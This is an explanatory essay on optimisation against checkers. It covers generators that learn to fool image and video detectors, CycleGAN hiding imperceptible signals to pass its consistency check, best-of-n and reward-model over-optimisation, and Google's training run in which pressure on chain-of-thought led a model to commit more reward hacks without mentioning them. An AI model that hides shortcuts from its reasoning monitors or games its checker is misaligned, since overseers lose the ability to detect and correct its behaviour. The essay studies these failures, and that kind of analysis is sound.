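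Cao and colleagues conclude from the small later gains that one round is enough, since further rounds mostly revisit similar images. That is reasonable for detecting ordinary fakes from unfamiliar generators. But nobody had optimised the benchmark images against the retrained detector, so the result doesn't show that the detector had become hard to fool. StyleGAN2 evaded the classifiers in a new way in every round.

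Training against detectors can improve image quality. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, rewarded an image generator for fooling two detectors. GPT-5, acting as judge, then preferred its images to real photographs 43% of the time, up from 13%. A detector not used in the training was harder to fool, and its average "real" score rose only from 15 to 32 out of 100. The original generator's images had visible faults, such as oily-looking skin, so there was more to correct than in StyleGAN2's faces.

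### How reliable current detectors are

Public detectors usually face an easier test, with unfamiliar generators that nobody has trained against the detector. Detector research labels errors the opposite way from the earlier sections. A false positive is a genuine item flagged as AI-made, and a missed fake corresponds to an accepted error.

Image detectors do badly even on the milder test. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them with false claims about events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The detector with the best record had averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 61% on this one.

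Changing the cut-off would not make that detector accurate. Its AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random genuine image, fell from 98.6% to 56.6%, and guessing gives 50%. New generators are one possible cause, but the collection also contains slightly edited real photographs and images degraded by resharing. For 17 of the 20 edits with a known original, most detectors classified both versions as genuine.

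General-purpose models that can read images did better. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If one image in twenty were fake, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Such models also use clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped captions, watermarks and other surroundings from 126 of the images, the models' average detection rate on those images fell by 13 percentage points.

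Adding more detectors has limited benefit because they miss many of the same images. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors tested classified the image as real. Yu and colleagues also paired detectors of different types and flagged an image if either one did. This improved balanced accuracy in only a little over half of the pairs, because pairing also combines the detectors' false alarms.

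Video detectors have done even worse. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven conventional detectors on fakes from nine video generators, which were given the first frame of real clips of wars, disasters and other public events and generated what followed. With the cut-off set so that 5% of real clips were wrongly flagged, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that would be caught by flagging 5% of clips at random.

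The same detectors had AUCs of 68% to 99% in earlier public tests but averaged 44% to 57% across the nine generators here. The tests used different videos, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar generators. For six of the detectors, the earlier figures were for LTX, one of the nine generators, and all six scored lower on it this time, with one falling from 90% to 51%. Something other than the choice of generator must therefore have contributed.

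File format is one possible explanation. Liang and colleagues encoded real and generated clips in the same way, and Chai and colleagues had found that a difference in image format alone could let a classifier score perfectly. But low scores also occur outside the new benchmark. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), the source of those six earlier figures, reports that one video classifier averaged an AUC of only 52% across eleven other generators.

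Help Net Security's *Product showcase* reported a false positive in September 2026. The reviewer gave a detection app a video they had recorded at a concert, and the app labelled it 100% AI-generated. The app takes the median score of 15 frames, which guards against a few odd frames, but it had misjudged all 15. The result shows that a score of 100% can be wrong, though one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

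Text detectors are far more accurate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. One member of the team works for the company that makes it. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents and caught about 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Given the sample size, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.03%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, did about as well, with one false positive.

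These figures apply most clearly to texts written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. On a smaller sample, Gemini 4 Carbon detected AI prose only 79% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas. On recent news, it flagged 0.5% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human-written, though nobody could confirm who wrote them. Desai and colleagues didn't train a generator to evade the detectors, so their results don't show how well Pangram would withstand the method that defeated the StyleGAN2 classifiers.

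The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low rates for Pangram and its competitor GPTZero when only the label "AI" counted. Including "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. The study could not estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed, because there was no record of which applicants had used AI.

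## Outputs that pass the check by hiding information

The discriminators and detectors in the earlier cases judge only how an output looks. If a generator turns an aerial photograph into a street map, the result has to look like a map and also show the right place. A developer with no correct maps to compare against can check the second requirement by testing whether another network can rebuild the photograph from the map. CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, combines this test with discriminators. It learned to pass both by adding to its maps a signal that people can't see.

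### CycleGAN's two checks

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs, which are expensive to collect. It can turn horses into zebras or summer scenes into winter ones. For photographs and maps, one network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph G(y).

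The first check consists of two discriminators, one for each collection. The map discriminator judges whether overlapping 70-by-70-pixel patches look like parts of real maps, but it doesn't receive the photograph as input. F could therefore turn every photograph into a realistic map of somewhere else and still get a perfect score. Zhu and colleagues point out that a large enough network could pair photographs with maps in any random order and still match the distribution of real maps.

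To rule this out, they added a second check, the cycle-consistency loss. It measures how far each image is from the version that comes back after a round trip through both networks:

consistency loss = average of |G(F(x)) − x| over photographs + average of |F(G(y)) − y| over maps

The bars stand for the total absolute difference between pixel values. Training adjusts F and G to reduce the two discriminator losses plus ten times this quantity. Zhu and colleagues compare the idea to translating a sentence from English into French and back. If the original sentence comes back, the French version presumably kept its meaning.

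That inference is sound only if the second translator works from the meaning of the French. The consistency loss doesn't require G to rebuild the photograph from the roads and buildings that a person would see on the map. Any difference in pixel values that helps G rebuild the photograph reduces the loss just as well.

### Why an ordinary map fails the test

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) notes that a single map fits a vast number of photographs, which may differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Photographs and maps therefore violate Zhu and colleagues' assumption that each image in one collection corresponds to exactly one in the other.

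Take two photographs, x₁ and x₂, that differ only in such details. If F draws an ordinary map, it draws the same map m for both. G then gets the same input twice and has to return the same photograph, G(m), both times. By the triangle inequality,

|G(m) − x₁| + |G(m) − x₂| ≥ |x₁ − x₂|

so the average error for the pair is at least half the difference between the photographs. No amount of training can remove this error while the two maps remain identical.

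F can avoid the error by making the maps very slightly different. It might draw a roof in one shade of grey if the real roof is dark and in a barely lighter shade if it is white. G can learn to detect the difference, but the map still looks normal. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels can hide a lot of information this way. It has 196,608 brightness values, and each can store one bit by either staying the same or shifting by one level out of 256. That adds up to about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

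To use such a signal, G has to amplify tiny differences. If two roofs differ by 100 brightness levels but their maps differ by only 2, G has to magnify that difference fifty times. It will also magnify other small disturbances, so a hidden signal should be easy to destroy.

The problem affects only the round trip that starts from a photograph. When the trip starts from a map, G can add any plausible roofs and trees, and F can discard them.

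### How Chu and colleagues found the signal

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, with 500 passes through the data, then tested it on photographs not used in training. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph rebuilt from that map had the dots in the right places. They saw similar recoveries with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images.

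When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked blank. A real map treated the same way had no such pattern, so the generated maps contained something extra. To find out whether G was using it, they altered the maps before passing them to G.

They added random noise to each map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed, averaging over 50 photographs. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three brightness levels. A person would not notice that much noise on a map. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

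Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels shift together, had much less effect. Chu and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the photograph is in faint differences between nearby pixels. The visible map's roads and blocks vary more smoothly, so G evidently used them much less.

A test with edited photographs gives better evidence of a working code than sensitivity to noise, which could just mean that G is fragile. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a grass field in one copy of a photograph and in a different place in another copy. They ran both copies through F and subtracted the original map from each result, which left two faint patterns, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both patterns to the original map, G rebuilt a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, although F had never processed a photograph containing both.

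For small signals like these, G behaves almost linearly:

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (effect of Δ′) + (effect of Δ″)

G therefore responds very differently to random noise and to the faint patterns that F produces. The code also depends on context. A tree's pattern extended far beyond the tree, though G could still rebuild the tree after the experimenters removed the distant part. When they added the pattern to the map of a different photograph, G did not always produce a tree, and the result sometimes contained flaws.

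The map discriminator could in principle have detected the hidden signal, since it receives the same pixels as G and real maps lack the signal. But it evidently did not penalise the signal enough to stop F from using it, just as some GAN discriminators miss flaws that a freshly trained classifier can find. Chu and colleagues did not train a fresh classifier on the maps, so they can't say how easily a better discriminator would have detected the signal.

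### A checker that learns to accept

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. To attack G this way, Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x* and an unrelated map, then adjusted the map's pixels step by step to reduce |G(y) − x*|, where y is the adjusted map. For virtually any starting map, they found a version that looked the same to a person but made G produce the target photograph.

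This result undermines the consistency check more than the dots on the roof do. The check was supposed to catch maps of the wrong place, but such a map can still lead to an accurate reconstruction if it contains a faint added signal. A low consistency loss is therefore poor evidence that a map matches its photograph.

The attack reduces a quantity with almost the same form as the consistency loss, |G(F(x)) − x|. The attacker adjusts one map directly, while training adjusts F, the network that produces all the maps. Chu and colleagues therefore describe training as a continual adversarial attack by F on G.

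In an ordinary attack, the target network stays fixed or its developers train it to resist. But G is also trained to reduce the consistency loss, which falls when the attack succeeds. Chu and colleagues suggest that this training makes G easier to attack. As evidence, they found that as training went on, smaller changes to a map were enough to produce a convincing target photograph.

That finding fits their explanation but doesn't fully establish it. The attack might also be harder early in training because G is still bad at producing convincing photographs from any map. A comparison with a G trained without the consistency loss would separate the two effects. Chu and colleagues instead compare the attack on CycleGAN with earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another kind of network that compresses and rebuilds images. Those attacks required visible changes to the input. The original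 CycleGAN trained for 200 passes through the data, so it may also have had less time to become this sensitive.

Even so, the training objective does not reward G for rejecting hidden information. A GAN's discriminator scores better when it detects the generator's outputs, and this opposition keeps it useful as a check. G is part of the consistency check, but it scores better when the check passes. If a developer trains part of a checker on the same objective as the generator, the two will probably learn to satisfy it together.

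Chu and colleagues propose removing the reason to hide information by adding a fourth channel to the map's usual three colour channels, to hold the details that a map leaves out. F could then store the roof dots there openly, and G would no longer need to amplify faint signals. They left this for future work. They also suggest that preventing F from hiding information might force the networks to learn more meaningful correspondences. The consistency loss still could not reach zero, because ordinary maps would leave out details that G needs.

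### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can also hide information by leaving it out of that reasoning. Developers use automatic monitors to search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google considers this one of its most effective monitoring techniques. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no direct reward for leaving something out of its reasoning.

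Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that also put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. To estimate the effects of such training, Google measured signs of reward hacking, or shortcuts, in the model's solutions and how often its reasoning mentioned them.

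During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would therefore reflect less writing about hacking rather than fewer openly discussed hacks. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the hacking got worse.

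A made-up example shows how pressure on the reasoning can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns an average reward of 0.4, because it often fails. A shortcut earns 1 if the reasoning doesn't mention it, and 0.2 if it does, because of a 0.8 penalty. Training will make the mentioned shortcuts rarer, as the developer hoped, but it will favour unmentioned shortcuts over honest attempts. In Google's run, the reasoning already left out about one hack in nine at the start, so training had examples to reinforce.

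Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reward could not access the reasoning. The amount of text about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. These were only two small runs, so the size of the effect in other models remains uncertain.

Other companies have accidentally exposed written reasoning to the reward function, perhaps with less harm. After OpenAI graded reasoning by mistake, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Its report, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally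 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two other Claude models before anyone noticed it. The harm probably depends on how the reward function uses the text. A penalty for shortcuts gives a model a direct reason to stop mentioning them, while a reward function that receives the reasoning but mainly scores the answer may have little effect.

Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal. This removes the direct pressure to hide information, but a model may still be able to omit things. Mowshowitz reads the report as showing that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A model that needs to write down its steps to solve a problem has less freedom to omit them.

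### A hidden signal and a missing one

In both cases, developers relied on an indirect sign of what they cared about, and training improved the sign without improving what it stood for. Accurate reconstructions were not evidence that CycleGAN's maps were faithful, nor was the drop in talk about shortcuts evidence that Google's model took fewer of them.

But the two checks created opposite incentives. CycleGAN's consistency loss rewarded F for preserving information, while the discriminator discouraged F from doing so visibly, so F hid the information in the map and G learned to read it. In Google's run, the pressure on the reasoning discouraged the model from writing certain information down, so the model more often left it out. No second network had to recover that information, and the measurements show no sign that the model encoded it in the text.

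A test that exposes a hidden signal can therefore miss an omission. For a model's reasoning, the equivalent of adding noise to a map would be to reword the reasoning, have the model continue from the new version, and see whether its answers get worse. Rewording should disrupt a code carried by the exact choice of words, but it wouldn't reveal a shortcut the model simply hadn't mentioned, because there would be no code to disrupt.

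Finding an omission requires evidence from outside the reasoning, which Google found in the solutions. But Google would not have counted a hack that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution, so the true share of silent hacks at the end of the run could have been higher than 36.4%.

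## Picking the best of many answers with a verifier

Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, can expose a checker's errors even when the generator isn't trained against that checker. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced this use of a trained verifier for mathematics, at about the same time as another team tried something similar. They also found that drawing more answers eventually makes the selected answer worse, which is the method's main weakness.

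### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe and colleagues worked with GSM8K, their own collection of about 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A single wrong step usually ruins a solution, and the language models of the time made such mistakes often. The team used models from the GPT-3 family, mostly with 6 billion or 175 billion parameters, and trained the verifier in three steps:

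1. They fine-tuned a generator on 7,500 training problems, stopping after two passes through the data. With more training, its solutions became too alike, and fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 attempts.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right, which gave about 750,000 labelled solutions.
3. They trained a separate model for one pass to predict these labels.

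For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. The verifier gave a probability that the solution was correct, without a written analysis, and updated it after every token (a word or part of one). Versions that gave only one score at the end learned faster at first but performed worse in the end.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator that answered once, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger. With small training sets, the verifier did not help, probably because it memorised the correct answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning.

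The labels also counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so the verifier learned to accept some bad reasoning. The verifier's size mattered less than the generator's, since a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

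"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) reports that the accuracy of its 6-billion-parameter system rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell. The paper suggests that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that fool the verifier, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit.

To fix this, they chose the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions. The vote worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

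### Why search finds errors without any training

Suppose a generator solves a hard problem 2% of the time. The verifier gives every correct solution a score of 0.9 and almost every wrong one a lower score, but one solution in 2,000 is wrong in a way that earns 0.99. Best-of-n then succeeds if the n solutions include at least one correct solution and none of the misleading ones. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.0005, the probability of success is

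(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − p − q)ⁿ

| Solutions drawn (n) | At least one is correct | At least one fools the verifier | Selected solution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.5% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 4.9% | 82.5% |
| 200 | 98.2% | 9.5% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| 3,200 | almost 100% | 79.8% | 20.2% |

The generator and verifier are the same in every row. At first, extra solutions help mainly by supplying a correct one. Once the set almost certainly includes a correct solution, adding more can only create more chances to fool the verifier. A static test would easily miss this problem, because a random sample of 1,000 solutions has a 61% chance of containing no misleading ones.

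The example also shows why voting helps and why the number of voters should grow with n. On average, 3,200 solutions would include 64 correct ones and fewer than two misleading ones. The misleading ones would take the top places, but the correct answer would still easily win a vote among the top 30. With 100 solutions, only about two would be correct, so most of the votes among the top 30 would be for wrong answers. Voting fails if misleading solutions are common and give the same wrong answer.

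Real scores vary more smoothly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the standard deviation matters more as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at about

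n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a difference in means of 1.5 and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 90. Increasing the difference in means to 2 raises n* to about 3,000. The formula is approximate and ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows that small changes in the scores can greatly shift the turning point.

Yano and colleagues tested whether real scores have this pattern by using six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy kept rising in some settings, but levelled off or fell in others.

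They also tried to stop sampling before the decline. Their method fits two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, assumes that the curve with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and estimates n*. This improved accuracy and saved computation where best-of-n accuracy declined, but didn't help where it kept rising. The method could fail when wrong answers have the higher mean, because it has no labels to check its assumption.

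### How much pressure best-of-n applies

The formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from ranking outputs by score. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score no higher than a given output. All n draws fall at or below u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs. Since the average of log u for these outputs is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

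This gives about 3.6 for n = 100 and about 5.0 for n = 400, so Cobbe and colleagues' verifier reached its peak with an increase of only 1.4 over its usual setting.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, because the density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n. When n is 400, an error that occurs once in 2,000 outputs can make up at most 20% of the selections. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely an output can become.

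Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, commonly believed to give the exact KL divergence, is an upper bound that is not always exact. If a generator has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most make one of them certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when duplicates among the n draws are very unlikely, which is more plausible for long written solutions than for one-word answers.

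### Measuring the rise and fall

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and having humans judge them all would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and defined its scores as the truth. They used its 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

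With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

The decline is slow as n increases because d grows slowly. If a system followed this curve and peaked at n = 400, it would have lost only about 4% of its gain by n = 3,200. The drop to 20% in the numerical example is much steeper because the misleading solutions in that example outrank every correct one.

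Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, the best achievable gold score rose with proxy size, and α and β changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β fell as proxies grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance.

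In this experiment, a more capable generator did not exploit the proxy more. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a checker deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

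They also considered why the gold score falls instead of just rising more slowly. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent random noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same variance, then an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. More selection would still improve the true quality, at half the rate the proxy score rises, so a decline requires some other kind of error.

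Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops being useful. In the bell-curve model of Yano and colleagues, the decline occurs because scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones. In both explanations, a checker's errors depend on the answer, so its average error is a poor guide to what will happen when it picks the best of many answers.

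The gold judge makes the experiment practical but also limits it. It is a language model of the same family as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that the measurements can't detect. The curves also don't show any difference between the gold judge's verdicts and what people want.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The evidence that quality declines is therefore stronger than the evidence that the curve contains a logarithm.

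Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gain from best-of-n rose roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings, but under both forms, more data brings slow gains.

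Whether a decline appears at practical values of n depends on the verifier's errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on models that control robots and introduced errors into the verifier. In one group of safety tasks, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 82% with 30 candidate actions to 70% with 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. These were among the worst cases, selected to show the effect. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. The gap between imperfect and perfect verifiers was larger for violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the imperfect verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. Verifier errors therefore usually reduced the benefit of extra candidates without reversing it.

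Other work has tried to remove the decline by changing the selection rule. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) argues against picking the highest-scoring answer when the reward model is uncertain, and proposes a rejection-sampling rule that relies less on very high scores. In its theory and experiments, the new rule did not get worse as n grew, while ordinary best-of-n did. The best achievable result still depends on the reward model's average squared error and on how often the generator produces good answers. Combining several reward models is another option, but according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

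Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) weakens the case for judging a checker by its static accuracy. It compared judges of stories that wrote out their reasoning with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But training story-writing models on the verdict-only judges' preferences produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a fixed 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

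A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can be a poor guide to how well it trains a writer model. In one case, training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer trained with the more accurate judge did better early on, peaking at 803 on a chess-style rating scale, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the writer trained with the untrained judge.

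The comparison between the two types of judge calls for caution because they differed in training method as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The benefit of size is better supported, at least for verdict-only judges. Making them larger kept improving the writer, even when they were already larger than the writer. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' results for proxy size.

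### Sampling until the verifier accepts

A developer can keep sampling until a verifier accepts an answer, instead of ranking a fixed number of answers. This avoids the search for the highest score, so accuracy doesn't have to fall as the number of attempts grows. But the verifier's precision still limits accuracy, because more attempts raise the chance that some answer passes without making a passing answer more likely to be correct.

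In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this ceiling for computer programs. They used the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks as verifiers and much larger sets of hidden tests as the ground truth. One problem was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers. Running the generator again would not have exposed this error.

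Weaker models wrote a larger share of programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several did this so often that even unlimited attempts could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any generator whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

The ceiling can also be lower than a quick measurement of precision suggests. Stroebl and colleagues describe a simple model with easy and hard tasks, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

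- 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.
- The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

On the first attempt, 55.9% of programs are correct and accepted, and 11.0% are wrong and accepted, so precision is 84%. But the tasks that remain after a rejection are mostly hard. Among programs accepted on the second attempt, only 58% are correct, and on the third only 42%. If the sampling continues until every task has an accepted program, accuracy approaches

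0.58 × 96.4% + 0.42 × 37.4% ≈ 72%

where the two percentages are the verifier's precision on easy and hard tasks. Unlimited sampling would therefore raise accuracy from 56% to 72%, and not to the 84% that a test on first attempts would suggest. Easy tasks supply most of the accepted programs in that test, whereas in the limit every hard task counts fully as well.

The developer may do best to stop much earlier if wrong programs do harm. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt in this example does more harm than good on average, so the developer should stop after two. If the harm is four times the benefit, only the first attempt is worth making. Using real samples from four models and the same four-to-one ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was never more than five attempts, even if computation was free.

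Better tests raise the limit on how accurate repeated sampling can get, and a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer removes that limit. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers for formal mathematics as an example. Rejecting a correct answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the generator can usually try again.

### More answers or more checks

A generative verifier can write a different analysis each time it runs, so a developer can run it several times on the same answer and average the verdicts. With a fixed amount of compute, the developer can then either generate more answers or check each answer more times.

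Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this approach with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer without a verifier. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each take as much compute as S(1 + λV) unchecked solutions. In their main experiment λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks used as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

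Verification looks much better than it is if the computation used for checking is ignored. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when the checks were counted, it needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%.

Other models and subjects showed a similar pattern. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%. The exact gains are uncertain because the tests were small. The main one used 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain means five more correct answers at most.

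Verification is more useful on hard problems. Majority voting fails when the generator makes the same mistake more often than it finds the right answer, and more samples won't change that. A good verifier can still pick out a rare correct solution. On the hardest level of the competition problems, verification improved on voting by up to a relative 30%. On a still harder competition, it almost doubled the success rate but used 256 times the computation.

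When Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for verification, it reached the same accuracy as the model without this training using as little as one-sixteenth of the computation. Verification could therefore become worthwhile at smaller compute budgets as verifiers improve.

Once the compute budget C was large enough to make verification worthwhile, they found that the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best number of solutions should therefore be about 3.7 times as large, and the best number of checks per solution about 2.5 times as large.

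These rules come from searches of at most 128 solutions, while Cobbe and colleagues' verifier peaked at 400, so they may not hold for much larger searches. A developer with a small budget would do better to start with majority voting, which levelled off at around 128 solutions in the main experiment, and to save repeated checks for problems where the most common answer is likely to be wrong.

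## Answer checkers used as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning optimizes against a verifier more strongly than best-of-n selection does. For mathematics, developers limit the risk by using the verifier only to check whether the policy's final answer matches a known reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied how well hand-written rules and language models do this, first on fixed sets of answers and then as the reward in training.

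### Rules that reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based verifiers. One mainly compares text, and the other two also interpret mathematical notation. The team took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, had language models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label whether each answer matched the reference answer.

On answers from the strongest model tested, all three verifiers had a precision of about 99% or higher. Recall was lower, averaging 86% for the string-comparing verifier (the figure the paper emphasises) and 92% and 93% for the other two. Typical mistakes were rejecting "45°" when the reference was π/4 and rejecting a formula written in an equivalent form. On science questions, where answers vary more in form, recall was only 35% to 58%.

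Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder problems, whose answers the rules often misjudge. The rules therefore become less suitable as the policy improves.

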